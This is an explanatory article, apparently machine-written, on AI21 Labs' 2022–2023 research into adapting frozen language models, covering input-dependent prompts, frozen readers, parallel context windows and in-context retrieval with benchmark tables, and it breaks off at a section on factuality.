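# AI21 Labs' research on retrieval-augmented and frozen language models

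## April 2022: adapting a language model without changing it

AI21 Labs is an artificial intelligence company in Tel Aviv, known for the Jurassic and Jamba language models. Ori Goshen, Yoav Shoham (a Stanford professor) and Amnon Shashua (chief executive of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems) founded it in 2017. According to VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*, the founders intended their first large model to challenge OpenAI's. In 2022 and 2023, the company's researchers published several papers on improving a large language model's answers without changing the model.

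A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters, which set the strength of the connections in a neural network. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights wherever it predicts badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. J1-Large, the AI21 model used in most of the work described below, had a window of 2,048 tokens.

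Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of a particular task, changing its weights to suit that task. This needs much more memory than running the model, because the computers must also hold correction terms for every weight. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that fine-tuning takes about ten times as many chips as running the model. Each fine-tuned copy is also another large model to store and serve.

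To answer factual questions, engineers often pair a retriever, which searches a document collection for relevant passages, with a reader, a language model that answers from those passages. Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, is a common test. The usual score, exact match, is the share of answers identical to an accepted one, which makes it harsh. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, examined 150 answers that had failed exact match and found only 62% of them plainly wrong. For example, "kennedy lc39b" was marked wrong as the launch site of the space shuttles because the only accepted answer was "florida".

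### The case for a frozen model

In April 2022, Levine, Dalmedigos and eleven colleagues at AI21 argued in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* that fine-tuning is often unnecessary. They proposed keeping one large model frozen, so that its weights never change, and training small modules around it.

AI21's researchers saw two problems with fine-tuning. It can cause forgetting, in which a model trained on some tasks gets worse at others far from them. It also makes tasks hard to add later, because a developer who has fine-tuned a model on fifty tasks has no guarantee that it will stay good at them after training on a fifty-first. The developer therefore has to retrain the model on all fifty-one together, which can cost millions of dollars. A frozen model keeps its existing abilities because its weights don't change, and separate modules attached to it cannot interfere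 with each other.

Methods for adapting frozen models already existed, but fine-tuned models still performed best in many settings. Levine and colleagues thought the add-ons these methods used were too small. Running a huge model takes so much computation that an add-on many times larger would barely increase the total. They built three larger add-ons and tested them in settings where fine-tuned models led.

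### A prompt written for each input

The starting point was prompt tuning. A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in J1-Large). Prompt tuning puts extra vectors that don't correspond to any word in front of the input and trains them until the frozen model does the task well. Using 400 such vectors means training 400 × 4,096, or about 1.6 million, numbers.

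The same vectors go in front of every input, which is fine for one task. For dozens of tasks at once it looks like a handicap, since earlier work had found that the best prompts for different tasks lie far apart. AI21's first method, input-dependent prompt tuning, therefore replaces the fixed prompt *p* with a prompt *p(x)* that a small network computes afresh from each input *x*:

- A frozen language encoder of 110 million parameters, T5-base, turns the input into a sequence of vectors. It has a small trained prompt of its own.
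- A trained attention network converts that sequence, whatever its length, into exactly 400 vectors.
- A trained matrix widens each vector from the encoder's 768 numbers to the 4,096 that J1-Large expects.

The trained parts have about 25 million parameters, and all the added components together increase running time by about 1%. Levine and colleagues report a 0.3% increase in parameters, but that figure leaves out the frozen encoder. With the encoder included, the increase is closer to 2%.

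AI21 compared its method with T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model that another group had fine-tuned on 55 datasets for tasks such as summarization, sentiment classification and question answering. AI21 trained its prompt generator on the same datasets and kept the 7-billion-parameter J1-Large frozen. With about half as many training examples as T0++, J1-Large with the prompt generator averaged 61.9 on the test sets, compared with 61.6 for T0++.

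The results behind that average varied by task. The frozen model scored clearly higher than T0++ on sentiment (91.9 to 84.6) and on recognizing paraphrases (66.8 to 62.9). It scored lower on summarization (35.9 to 40.0) and on turning structured data into text (50.7 to 57.9), the two groups of tasks that call for longer writing. T0++ also won on more individual datasets than the frozen model did. The frozen model's overall lead depends on a few large wins, and removing just the film-review dataset IMDb, where it scored 95.9 to 75.7, would put T0++ ahead. Levine and colleagues at one point describe the two models as "on par", which is about right.

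The two models also differed in more than how their developers adapted them. T0++ was larger, had a different architecture, and was pre-trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for J1-Large. J1-Large could take in longer inputs. Levine and colleagues list these differences, most of which favour T0++, so the result is respectable, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of freezing.

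A cleaner comparison is with ordinary prompt tuning, which uses a fixed prompt, on the same frozen model. With 400 vectors per prompt and a tenth of the training data, the fixed prompt averaged 61.5 on the development sets (questions held back to check progress during the work). The input-dependent prompt averaged 63.1, which is 1.6 points higher. Ordinary prompt tuning was closer to the fine-tuned model than the paper's framing might suggest.

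### The frozen reader

In question answering, the obstacle was the size of the context window. The leading reader models of the time took in about 100 retrieved passages per question. A model with a 2,048-token window could not do that without further training on long inputs, which was too expensive for huge models, so reader models rarely exceeded a billion parameters. AI21's researchers addressed the window's length later in 2022, but in April they accepted the limit and tried to make better use of the space.

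The document collection was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. The retriever, an existing program called DPR, converts every passage into a vector ahead of time. It then converts each question into a vector and returns the 100 passages with the closest vectors. This is fast but crude, because DPR never processes a question and a passage together. AI21 therefore added a re-ranker, a model of 110 million parameters that took the question and one passage as a single input and produced a relevance score. Scoring all 100 passages took roughly a tenth of the computation of one pass through the 7-billion-parameter model. The passages then went into the frozen model's context window in order of score until it was full. *Huge Frozen Language Models as Readers for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Levine, Ram and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper on this method alone, reports that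 17 passages fit on average. A trained prompt steered the frozen model towards extracting an answer from them.

The re-ranker did better on questions it had trained on than it would on new ones, so a prompt trained on those rankings would have adapted to more relevant passages than it would get in use. To avoid this, the researchers split the training questions in half, trained a re-ranker on each half, and used each one to rank passages for the other half's questions.

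Re-ranking helps because a reader cannot extract an answer that is missing from its window. In DPR's order, the window contained the answer for 77.2% of the development questions. Re-ranking raised this to 80.4%, and exact match rose from 46.6 to 48.7. With a stronger retriever, a hybrid of the Spider and BM25 search methods, there was less room for improvement, and the gain shrank to 1.3 points.

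The table gives test scores on Natural Questions. FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder) and its successor FiD-Distill were prominent fine-tuned readers, and EMDR² combined a retriever and a reader that had been trained together.

| Reader | Parameters | Weights | Retriever | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 0.77 billion | fine-tuned | DPR | 51.4 |
| J1-Large | 7 billion | frozen | DPR | 49.9 |
| J1-Grande | 17 billion | frozen | DPR | 51.6 |
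| EMDR² | 0.22 billion | fine-tuned | its own | 52.5 |
| FiD-Distill | 0.77 billion | fine-tuned | improved DPR | 53.7 |
| J1-Large | 7 billion | frozen | Spider + BM25 | 51.9 |
| J1-Grande | 17 billion | frozen | Spider + BM25 | 53.7 |

With the same retriever as FiD, the frozen 17-billion-parameter model scored 0.2 percentage points higher. With stronger retrievers, it tied with FiD-Distill. Frozen readers can therefore match good fine-tuned ones, but this one needed about 22 times as many parameters. A company that already runs a 17-billion-parameter model for other purposes can turn it into a competent reader by adding a re-ranker and a prompt, but one that only needs question answering would do better with FiD.

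The comparison also covered only systems that generate their answers, and left out R2-D2, a fine-tuned system from 2021 that had reached 55.9. Fine-tuned systems moved well ahead four months after AI21's paper, when *Atlas* (2022) described an 11-billion-parameter reader, trained jointly with its retriever, that scored 60.4. It scored 64.0 with a copy of Wikipedia from about the time people asked the questions.

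Although the language model was frozen, the retriever, the re-ranker and the prompt had all been trained on the benchmark's roughly 80,000 training questions. A month earlier, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, had put Google search results into a model's prompt with no fine-tuning and no added parameters. *Atlas* gives scores of 32.7 and 38.4 for this method with the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, and the higher score required 450 runs of the model per question. The comparison is loose, because Gopher had only 15 worked examples and its passages came from the open web. Still, J1-Grande scored 15 points higher at a sixteenth the size, which suggests that the trained parts around it contributed much of the system's accuracy. In 2023, AI21 tried retrieval with no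 training at all.

### Running the model twice

The third method is for "closed-book" question answering, where the model has no documents and must answer from its weights alone. Levine and colleagues observed that existing methods ran the model once per question, so they tested two ways of adding a second run, both with the frozen J1-Large.

In the textual version, the model first uses a trained prompt to generate 16 candidate answers by random sampling. The same model then receives the question and the candidates, with a second trained prompt, and produces a final answer. This second pass could help because the candidates often include the right answer, in 33% of development questions with 16 samples and 44% with 64. But more samples also add more wrong candidates, and going from 16 to 64 brought no improvement.

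The neural version feeds the vectors from the first pass directly into the start of the second. The model would ordinarily convert these vectors into tokens, which loses information. The vectors instead go through the Connector, a trained two-layer network with 400 million parameters. The researchers first trained the Connector on ordinary text prediction, using up to 3% of J1-Large's pre-training data, and this step turned out to be important.

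On the Natural Questions test set, one pass with a trained prompt scored 21.6, two passes through text scored 23.4, and two passes through the Connector scored 26.0. The textual and neural two-pass versions seem to do different things. On questions for which none of 64 sampled answers was right, Levine and colleagues found that the textual version answered 3.8% correctly and the neural version 12%, so the Connector did more than help the model choose among answers it could already produce.

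They drew an economic conclusion: a developer might pay for better performance at the moment of answering instead of pre-training a larger model. Their evidence was a comparison with the 17-billion-parameter J1-Grande, on development data after a short training run:

| Set-up | Exact match |
|---|---|
| 7 billion, one pass, trained prompt | 17.1 |
| 7 billion, one pass, Connector in front | 18.6 |
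| 7 billion, two passes, Connector between | 20.8 |
| 17 billion, one pass, trained prompt | 22.1 |

The gap between the small model and the large one is 5.0 points, and the double pass recovers 3.7 of them, about three quarters. Computation per pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so two passes plus the Connector (7 + 0.4 + 7 = 14.4 billion) take about 15% less computation than one pass through the 17-billion-parameter model, for a somewhat worse result. The saving in memory is larger, because both passes use the same stored weights, so the system stores 7.4 billion parameters instead of 17 billion. Making the second pass only on hard questions would save more computation. If one question in four needed it, the average would fall to about 8.9 billion. But the experiments ran every question twice, and a working system would need a way to tell which questions are hard.

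The second row of the table further complicates the claim. A Connector with only one pass already gains 1.5 points over the trained prompt, because it has extra trained parameters. The second pass adds the other 2.2 points, a bit under half of the gap. J1-Grande had no Connector and might have done better with one.

Levine and colleagues wrote that a frozen model could also compete with leading fine-tuned ones in closed-book answering. Their own results don't support this, because the tables for this method include no fine-tuned model, although the paper cites the obvious source for one. Roberts and colleagues had fine-tuned models of several sizes on the same benchmark two years earlier. Their smallest model, with 220 million parameters, scored 25.9, the same as AI21's 7-billion-parameter model run twice. Their 11-billion-parameter model scored 32.6, and 34.8 with additional pre-training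 on names and dates.

### Fine-tuning and answer-time computation since 2022

The main reason to freeze a model was that further training might make it forget what it had learned, but none of AI21's experiments measured forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) later did so by comparing almost 30 models before and after further training. It counted the questions that a model answered correctly before and wrongly after, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. Counting individual questions matters because an average score can stay level while a model loses one fact and gains another. In the training pipelines that developers use, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and far less than earlier studies had suggested. Knowledge of culture declined more than other knowledge, and one mathematics model forgot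 a lot across many subjects.

The method of fine-tuning also affects how much a model forgets. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning has it produce its own and rewards the good ones. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting with equal or better performance on the new task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning, in experiments on one 3-billion-parameter model, but found that the new task took longer to learn. Levine and colleagues were right that only an unchanged model is immune to forgetting, but forgetting looks like a weaker reason to give up fine-tuning altogether than it did in 2022.

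Their other argument, about adding tasks, has a gap, because the prompt generator is itself a network trained on 55 tasks together. To add another task, a developer must either train the generator further, and risk it forgetting earlier tasks, or build a second generator and decide for each input which one to use. Retraining 25 million parameters is easier than retraining 11 billion, but each training step still has to run through the whole frozen model.

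Developers now widely use a compromise, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which AI21's paper mentions as one of the existing frozen-model methods. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix *W* and adds a trained correction, so that the model computes with *W* + *γBA*, where *B* and *A* are two much smaller matrices and *γ* is a constant. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and on the small and medium datasets typical of this kind of training, but falls behind when the dataset exceeds the capacity of the added matrices. One server can hold a single base model with many such corrections and run them side by side, which is the arrangement Levine and colleagues wanted.

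But the correction acts inside the network, whereas AI21's trained prompts acted only on its input, and some evidence suggests that this matters. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a small network pre-trained to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias. No prompt, trained or otherwise, could adapt it optimally to coins with only two possible biases. Methods that change the weights have more scope to adapt the network in this way.

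The idea of using extra computation at answer time has fared better than that of leaving the weights unchanged. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from further training after pre-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps and continue from their own text, for longer on harder problems, which resembles AI21's textual method. But their developers change the weights to make them do this well, often with reinforcement learning.

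## December 2022: reading more text than the model's window holds

The frozen reader had room for about 17 passages because J1-Large could take in only 2,048 tokens. In December 2022, Ratner, Levine and colleagues at AI21 proposed a way around that limit that needed no training, in *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models*. They divided a long text among several copies of the window and let the model use all of them when it produced its answer.

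Windows were short mainly because of attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the ones before it. In every layer, the model computes a score for each pair of a token and an earlier token, which determines how much information passes from the earlier token to the later one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and so the work of scoring them. Windows were also limited because attention alone does not account for word order, so the model needs a signal for each token's position. The J1 models had learned one vector for each of the 2,048 positions in their window and had none for position 2,049.

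### How parallel windows work

The method distinguishes context tokens, such as examples or retrieved documents, from task tokens, such as the question. If the window holds *N* tokens and the task takes up *T* of them, *C* = *N* − *T* are left for context. With *B* parallel windows, the input can be up to *BC* + *T* tokens long. This requires modifying how the model works in two ways, neither of which changes its weights.

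The first change reuses the position numbers. The token in place *i* of the long input gets the position number

- ((*i* − 1) mod *C*) + 1, if it is a context token (*i* ≤ *BC*);
- *i* − (*B* − 1)*C*, if it is a task token (*i* > *BC*).

The position numbering therefore restarts at 1 in every window. The task tokens get the last *T* numbers, as if they followed a single full window. All position numbers stay within the range the model was trained on, and every window is equally close to the question.

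The second change restricts attention. A context token can attend only to tokens in its own window, at its own position or earlier. A task token can attend to tokens in any window at its own position or earlier, so the question has access to all the context. With one context window (*B* = 1), both rules match those of an ordinary language model.

Suppose the window holds 2,048 tokens, the task takes 48, and there are three windows. Each window then holds 2,000 context tokens, and the whole input has 3 × 2,000 + 48 = 6,048. Token 2,001 opens the second window and gets position 1. The first task token is number 6,001 in the input and gets position 2,001. The attention pairs add up as follows:

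| Pairs | Parallel windows | Ordinary attention, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the three windows | 6,003,000 | 6,003,000 |
| Between different windows | 0 | 12,000,000 |
| From task tokens to context | 288,000 | 288,000 |
| Among task tokens | 1,176 | 1,176 |
| Total | 6,292,176 | 18,292,176 |

One ordinary full window needs about 2.1 million pairs. For three times the context, the method needs three times as many pairs, while ordinary attention would need almost nine times as many. The difference is the 12 million pairs that would have connected one window to another. Leaving them out also explains most of the method's failures.

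### More examples in the prompt

Ratner and colleagues mainly tested the method on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no training. A prompt might list customer messages, each followed by its category, and end with a new message for the model to categorize. The window limits how many examples the model can get. J1's window holds 68 labelled film reviews, and three parallel windows hold 204.

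The researchers tested nine models on 15 classification datasets. The models ranged from a GPT-2 with 0.75 billion parameters to AI21's J1-Jumbo with 178 billion. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with as many examples as fit, and the parallel version used three windows to hold three times as many. Because results depend heavily on which examples go into the prompt, the researchers averaged them over 30 random selections (15 for the three largest models).

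On tasks with six classes or fewer, the extra examples made little difference. On tasks with more than six, the average gain was 7.4 points for J1-Large, 8.2 for J1-Grande and 8.7 for J1-Jumbo. On BANKING77, which has 77 categories of banking request, J1-Jumbo rose from 55.3% to 70.9%. Meta's LLaMA models gained less, from 2.3 points for the smallest to 7.1 for the largest, and the smallest got worse on the 150-class dataset CLINIC150.

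Two collections had both coarse and fine labels for the same texts, which helps separate the effect of the number of classes from other differences between datasets. On one, the J1 models gained an average of 2.6 points with 6 labels and 8.1 with 50. On the other, they gained 2.5 points with 18 labels and 9.0 with 68. The number of classes therefore seems to matter, probably because a single window has room for only a few examples of each.

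These comparisons combine the benefit of more examples with any harm from splitting them up. AI21 couldn't separate the two effects because its models couldn't fit all the examples in one window. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) later did so on BANKING77, using a Llama 2 model with a much longer window and 500 examples in blocks of 50. Accuracy was worst when the blocks were completely isolated. Letting each block attend to the one before it and to the very first block recovered 94% of the accuracy of full attention. Isolation therefore lowers accuracy even in classification, but in 2022 the alternative was to leave out most of the examples.

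### Documents in separate windows

AI21 also tried the method on retrieved documents. For Natural Questions, J1-Grande received between one and ten Wikipedia documents per window, chosen by the keyword-based retriever BM25. Three parallel windows scored higher than one at every setting, but they also held three times as many documents, which made it more likely that at least one document contained the answer.

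HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions each require two documents, gives a cleaner test. Each question came with ten documents, eight of them irrelevant, and all ten fitted into one ordinary window. The parallel version distributed the same ten at random over five windows, two in each. These are the exact-match scores:

| Model | Question type | One window | Five windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Large | comparison | 15.3 | 21.5 |
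| J1-Large | bridge | 21.6 | 16.5 |
| J1-Grande | comparison | 20.9 | 28.7 |
| J1-Grande | bridge | 27.1 | 24.0 |

For a comparison question, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams, the model can find each number separately. It can then compare them using the task tokens, which attend to both windows. Splitting the documents loses nothing here, and it puts all of them equally close to the question.

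A bridge question requires one fact to find the next, as in "when was the singer of Radiohead born?" One document identifies the singer as Thom Yorke and another gives his date of birth. If both are in one window and the document about the band comes first, the model can connect Yorke with Radiohead as it processes his biography. If they are in separate windows it can't, and both steps have to happen at the task tokens. A random split puts the two documents in the same window only one time in nine. Ratner and colleagues thought some further training might be needed to encode such relations between windows.

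### Averaging separate predictions

In May 2023, Yang, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University questioned whether the altered attention was necessary in *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows*. They ran an unmodified model once per window, each time with the test question at the end, and took a weighted average of the predicted labels. They compared this with AI21's method on 11 of the same classification datasets, using LLaMA 7B and Vicuna 13B.

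Averaging and parallel windows almost always scored about the same. On BANKING77 with LLaMA 7B, averaging scored 46.6 and parallel windows 46.7, against 41.8 for a single window. On CLINIC150 both scored 68.0. The one big difference was on the 50-class version of the TREC question dataset, where averaging scored 55.4 and parallel windows 44.5 with LLaMA. That result may be a misprint, since the paper gives the same average and spread for Vicuna.

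For classification, this is a strong objection. Averaging is simpler, works with any model that exposes its label probabilities, and needs practically the same amount of computation. In the worked example, three separate runs need 6,294,528 attention pairs, about 2,400 more than parallel windows. AI21's main practical finding still holds, though, because the extra examples helped. Yang and colleagues concluded that parallel windows are simply a weighted average of the windows' predictions, but matching scores on classification aren't enough to establish that.

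Their other experiment used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples show intermediate steps and the model writes out its own before answering. The questions came from HotpotQA, this time without documents. With 18 worked examples, LLaMA 7B scored 20.27 with one window, 19.53 with two and 18.27 with three. Among the wrong answers the researchers examined, reasoning errors made up 34% with parallel windows and 16% without. The most common kind was misunderstanding the question.

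A drop of two points is ten questions out of the 500 tested. All 18 examples fitted into one window, so splitting them across parallel windows added no text. The ordinary prompt had scored 20.13 with six examples and didn't improve with more. The experiment therefore measures the harm of splitting but not the benefit of fitting in more text. That harm can be severe. With three examples, one per window, LLaMA's score fell from 18.60 to 0.67.

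The Tsinghua group tested no model above 13 billion parameters, whereas AI21's largest gains came from larger models. The group also didn't try averaging on retrieved documents. Corallo and Papotti (2026) later tried this in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, as part of a method that needs no training. They run the model on each document separately. For every token of the answer, they adjust the candidates for the document's relevance and for what the model would predict without a document, then take the strongest candidate from any document. Every run continues from that token, so a name found in one document can guide how the model reads another.

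With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, taking the strongest candidate scored 64 on HotpotQA and 85 on Natural Questions. Taking a weighted average instead scored 56 and 87. Averaging therefore works well when one document contains the answer, but loses accuracy when the model has to combine two documents.

### Encoding documents once and reusing them

Longer windows have since made AI21's original purpose less pressing, but separate encoding is now also used to save computation. For each token, each layer of a model produces two vectors, called the key and the value, which later tokens use in attention. A server can store these vectors in a KV cache. Normally a passage's vectors depend on everything before it, so the server can reuse them only after exactly the same text. If the model encodes the passage in its own window, the server can reuse the stored vectors for any question that needs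 that passage, after adjusting the passage's position numbers.

Ma, Wang and Lan tested this in *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (2024) with an 8-billion-parameter model on four question-answering benchmarks. Switching to separate encoding without training cut average accuracy from 66.1% to 49.9%. Fine-tuning the model on the new attention pattern raised it to 70.0%. Some of that improvement came from practice on retrieval questions, since a model fine-tuned on the same data with ordinary attention averaged 71.3%. Separate encoding was therefore 1.3 points less accurate after fine-tuning, but it was much faster. For a 32,000-token input whose passages were already stored, the first token of the answer took 45 milliseconds instead of 3,638.

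This solution changes the model's weights, which AI21 had set out to avoid, and the training didn't carry over well to other tasks. In *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Ma's model on LongBench, a broad collection of long-text tasks. It scored 32.8 with separate encoding, against 40.4 for the original model with ordinary attention. They trained four other models with their own method, in which a frozen copy of the original model guides the new one, and each came within half a point of its original score or exceeded it.

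In *APE*, Yang, Chen and Chen (2025) did not change the model's weights. They traced much of the damage to the first few tokens of a text, which attract a large share of attention whatever their content. With several windows, the question attends to several sets of these tokens. APE puts one shared prefix before all the windows, then adjusts how sharply attention concentrates and how much of it the context receives. The prefix helped most, which is consistent with Ratner and colleagues' finding, in the appendix to AI21's paper, that giving each window its own beginning-of-text token made results worse.

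APE kept 98% of the performance of ordinary reading in retrieval and 93% in in-context learning, and fell furthest short on school mathematics problems. These figures may not hold everywhere. When Corallo and Papotti gave a Mistral model 90 documents per question, it scored 27 on HotpotQA with APE, compared with 64 with ordinary reading and 66 with their own method. APE's settings need tuning for each use, which its developers list as a limitation.

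Storage is another constraint. By Corallo and Papotti's count, the vectors for 1,222 short passages take up about 11 gigabytes, or 9 megabytes per passage. At that rate, the 21 million Wikipedia passages that AI21 searched in April 2022 would need about 190 terabytes. According to *DARIC* (2026), the expense of training also limits the use of fine-tuned methods, and recent systems instead recompute selected parts of the stored passages for each question.

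Like AI21's earlier work, one recent method adds a small trained component to a frozen model. In *SemPIC*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply a LoRA correction while the model encodes documents for storage, then switch it off so that the unchanged model answers the questions. They tested three models on four tasks, scoring the word overlap between each answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. Separate encoding with no adaptation averaged 0.17, the trained correction 0.60 and ordinary reading 0.62. The correction has to be trained separately for each model, and it worked less well on kinds of documents it hadn't been trained on. The largest remaining gap was on MuSiQue, whose questions, like AI21's bridge questions, require chaining facts from several documents. The correction averaged 0.31 on that task, compared with 0.42 for ordinary reading.

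## 2023: placing retrieved documents in the prompt, and measuring factuality

Parallel windows gave a model room for more documents but did not determine which ones to use. In early 2023, Ram, Levine and colleagues at AI21 used a search program to choose documents repeatedly while a frozen model generated text. They described this method, In-Context RALM (retrieval-augmented language modelling), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*.

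Language models state falsehoods, especially on uncommon subjects, and don't give sources. Their weights also contain nothing about events after their training or about private documents, such as the company files that AI21 later sold tools for querying. Models still often guess when they lack a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that allows no documents or search tools and tells models to answer only if confident. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the test, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong answer to 51% of the questions it failed to get right, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

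Earlier systems had used retrieval to address these problems, but they required changes to the model. The best known was RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) described in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. RETRO divides a text into chunks of 64 tokens and searches for passages similar to each chunk. A separate encoder converts the passages into vectors, and the model uses these vectors, through additional attention layers, to predict the text that follows. With a database of 2 trillion tokens, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1 on a broad collection of text, with 25 times fewer parameters. Its developers usually trained it from scratch. They could also add the new layers to an existing model, but this required further training and access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model rarely have.

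### Retrieving while the model writes

In-Context RALM puts the retrieved passage in the prompt as ordinary text. It repeats four steps:

1. Take the last 32 tokens of the text as a search query.
2. Find the best-matching passage and place it in front of the text.
3. Have the unchanged model predict the next four tokens.
4. Discard the passage and start again with the longer text.

If the passage and the text together exceed the window, the oldest part of the text drops out. The probability of a whole text of *n* tokens is then

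*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = ∏ᵢ *p*(*x*ᵢ | [*R*(*q*ᵢ); *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁])

Here *R*(*q*) is the passage that the retriever returns for query *q*, and the square brackets mean that the passage is joined to the preceding text. The retrieval stride *s* is the number of tokens between searches, and the query length ℓ is the number of tokens in each query. The query *q*ᵢ consists of the ℓ tokens ending at position *s*⌊(*i* − 1)/*s*⌋, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For example, with *s* = 4 and ℓ = 32, the model predicts token 103 using the passage found after token 100, with tokens 69 to 100 as the query.

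The best retriever in AI21's tests was BM25, which dates from the 1990s. It scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, gives rare words more weight, and corrects for the passage's length. BM25 did better than three neural retrievers, which compare vectors as DPR does, and it also needs much less computation. It worked best with queries of 32 tokens. Ram and colleagues suggest that shorter queries leave out too much context, while longer ones give too little weight to the most recent words, which matter most for predicting what comes next.

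More frequent retrieval improved the predictions but requires more computation. Writing 100 tokens takes 25 retrievals at a stride of 4 and two at RETRO's stride of 64. Each new passage changes the beginning of the prompt, so the model must recompute its stored vectors for all the text that follows. If the text already has 500 tokens and each passage has 150, the model would process about 600 tokens without retrieval, 1,500 with a stride of 64, and 17,500 with a stride of 4. The increase in time is smaller, because a model can read many tokens at once but must write them one by one. RETRO avoids this recomputation because its passages enter through separate layers.

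### Choosing the passage that helps prediction

AI21 mainly evaluated the method by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts an existing text. For a text of *n* words, perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) ∑ log *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the text's *i*-th word, given the words before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

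The main test text was WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. The passages also came from Wikipedia, but the researchers removed the test articles from the collection so that the retriever couldn't return the text the model had to predict. Retrieval with BM25 lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) from 20.0 to 16.6, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct next word from 5% to 6%.

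BM25's top result is often not the most useful passage, so the researchers tried two re-rankers on its top 16. The best passage would be the one that makes the upcoming words most probable, but those words haven't been written yet, so the first re-ranker uses the 16 most recent tokens instead. It places each candidate passage before the earlier text, has a language model calculate how probable those 16 tokens then are, and picks the passage that gives the highest probability. This requires no training, and the smallest GPT-2 chose almost as well as the largest. However, it takes 400 model runs to write 100 tokens, because the model must score 16 candidates for each of 25 retrievals.

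The second re-ranker was a small network trained to predict which passage would help. At each of 300,000 points in WikiText-103's training articles, the researchers ran the frozen GPT-2 Small with every candidate passage and recorded the probability it gave to the true next words. The re-ranker learned to give high scores to the passages that had raised this probability. Like the re-ranker in AI21's 2022 system, it was trained while the language model stayed frozen, but it needed no labelled questions.

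*REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023), developed at the same time, uses a similar signal from a frozen model to train the retriever itself. It also puts one document in each run of the model and takes a weighted average of the runs, an averaging step the Tsinghua group later used too.

These are the word-level perplexities on WikiText-103:

| Model | Parameters | No retrieval | BM25 | BM25, untrained re-ranker | BM25, trained re-ranker |
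|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.11 billion | 37.5 | 29.6 | 28.6 | 26.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.35 billion | 26.3 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.76 billion | 22.0 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 16.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 20.0 | 16.6 | 16.1 | 15.4 |

GPT-2 Medium with BM25 did slightly better than GPT-2 Large without it, and with the trained re-ranker it did slightly better than GPT-2 XL. For GPT-2 XL, BM25 cut perplexity by about a fifth on legal documents and news, but by less than a tenth on scientific papers and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

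Results for larger models were less consistent. With retrieval, Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model matched the 66-billion-parameter version, but this tenfold reduction in size doesn't seem to be a general rule. For Meta's later LLaMA models, the gain nearly disappeared at the largest size tested. Perplexity fell from 9.9 to 8.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 8.5 to 7.6 for the 13-billion one, but only from 6.3 to 6.1 for the 33-billion one. LLaMA-33B may have memorized much of Wikipedia, which was in its training data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the OPT models had also trained on Wikipedia.

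### Answering questions with two passages

The researchers also tested whether a model could answer questions from retrieved passages with no training and no worked examples. They switched to the DPR retriever and put its top two passages before each question. Since the system retrieves only once per question, the cost of repeated searches doesn't arise. The scores are exact match:

| Model | Natural Questions, no passages | Natural Questions, two passages | TriviaQA, no passages | TriviaQA, two passages |
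|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.3 | 28.0 | 47.5 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 12.0 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 13.7 | 32.3 | 58.3 | 62.7 |

On Natural Questions, adding two passages to the prompt helped far more than using a larger model. The smallest LLaMA with passages scored twice as high as the largest without them. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the models could already answer about half the questions without passages, so there was less to gain.

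This is stronger evidence for the method's usefulness than the perplexity results, because each answer is scored as either a match or a miss. But one part of the system, DPR, had been trained on Natural Questions. The best score was also far below the 51.6 that AI21's frozen reader had reached with DPR in 2022.

### Whether better prediction means truer text

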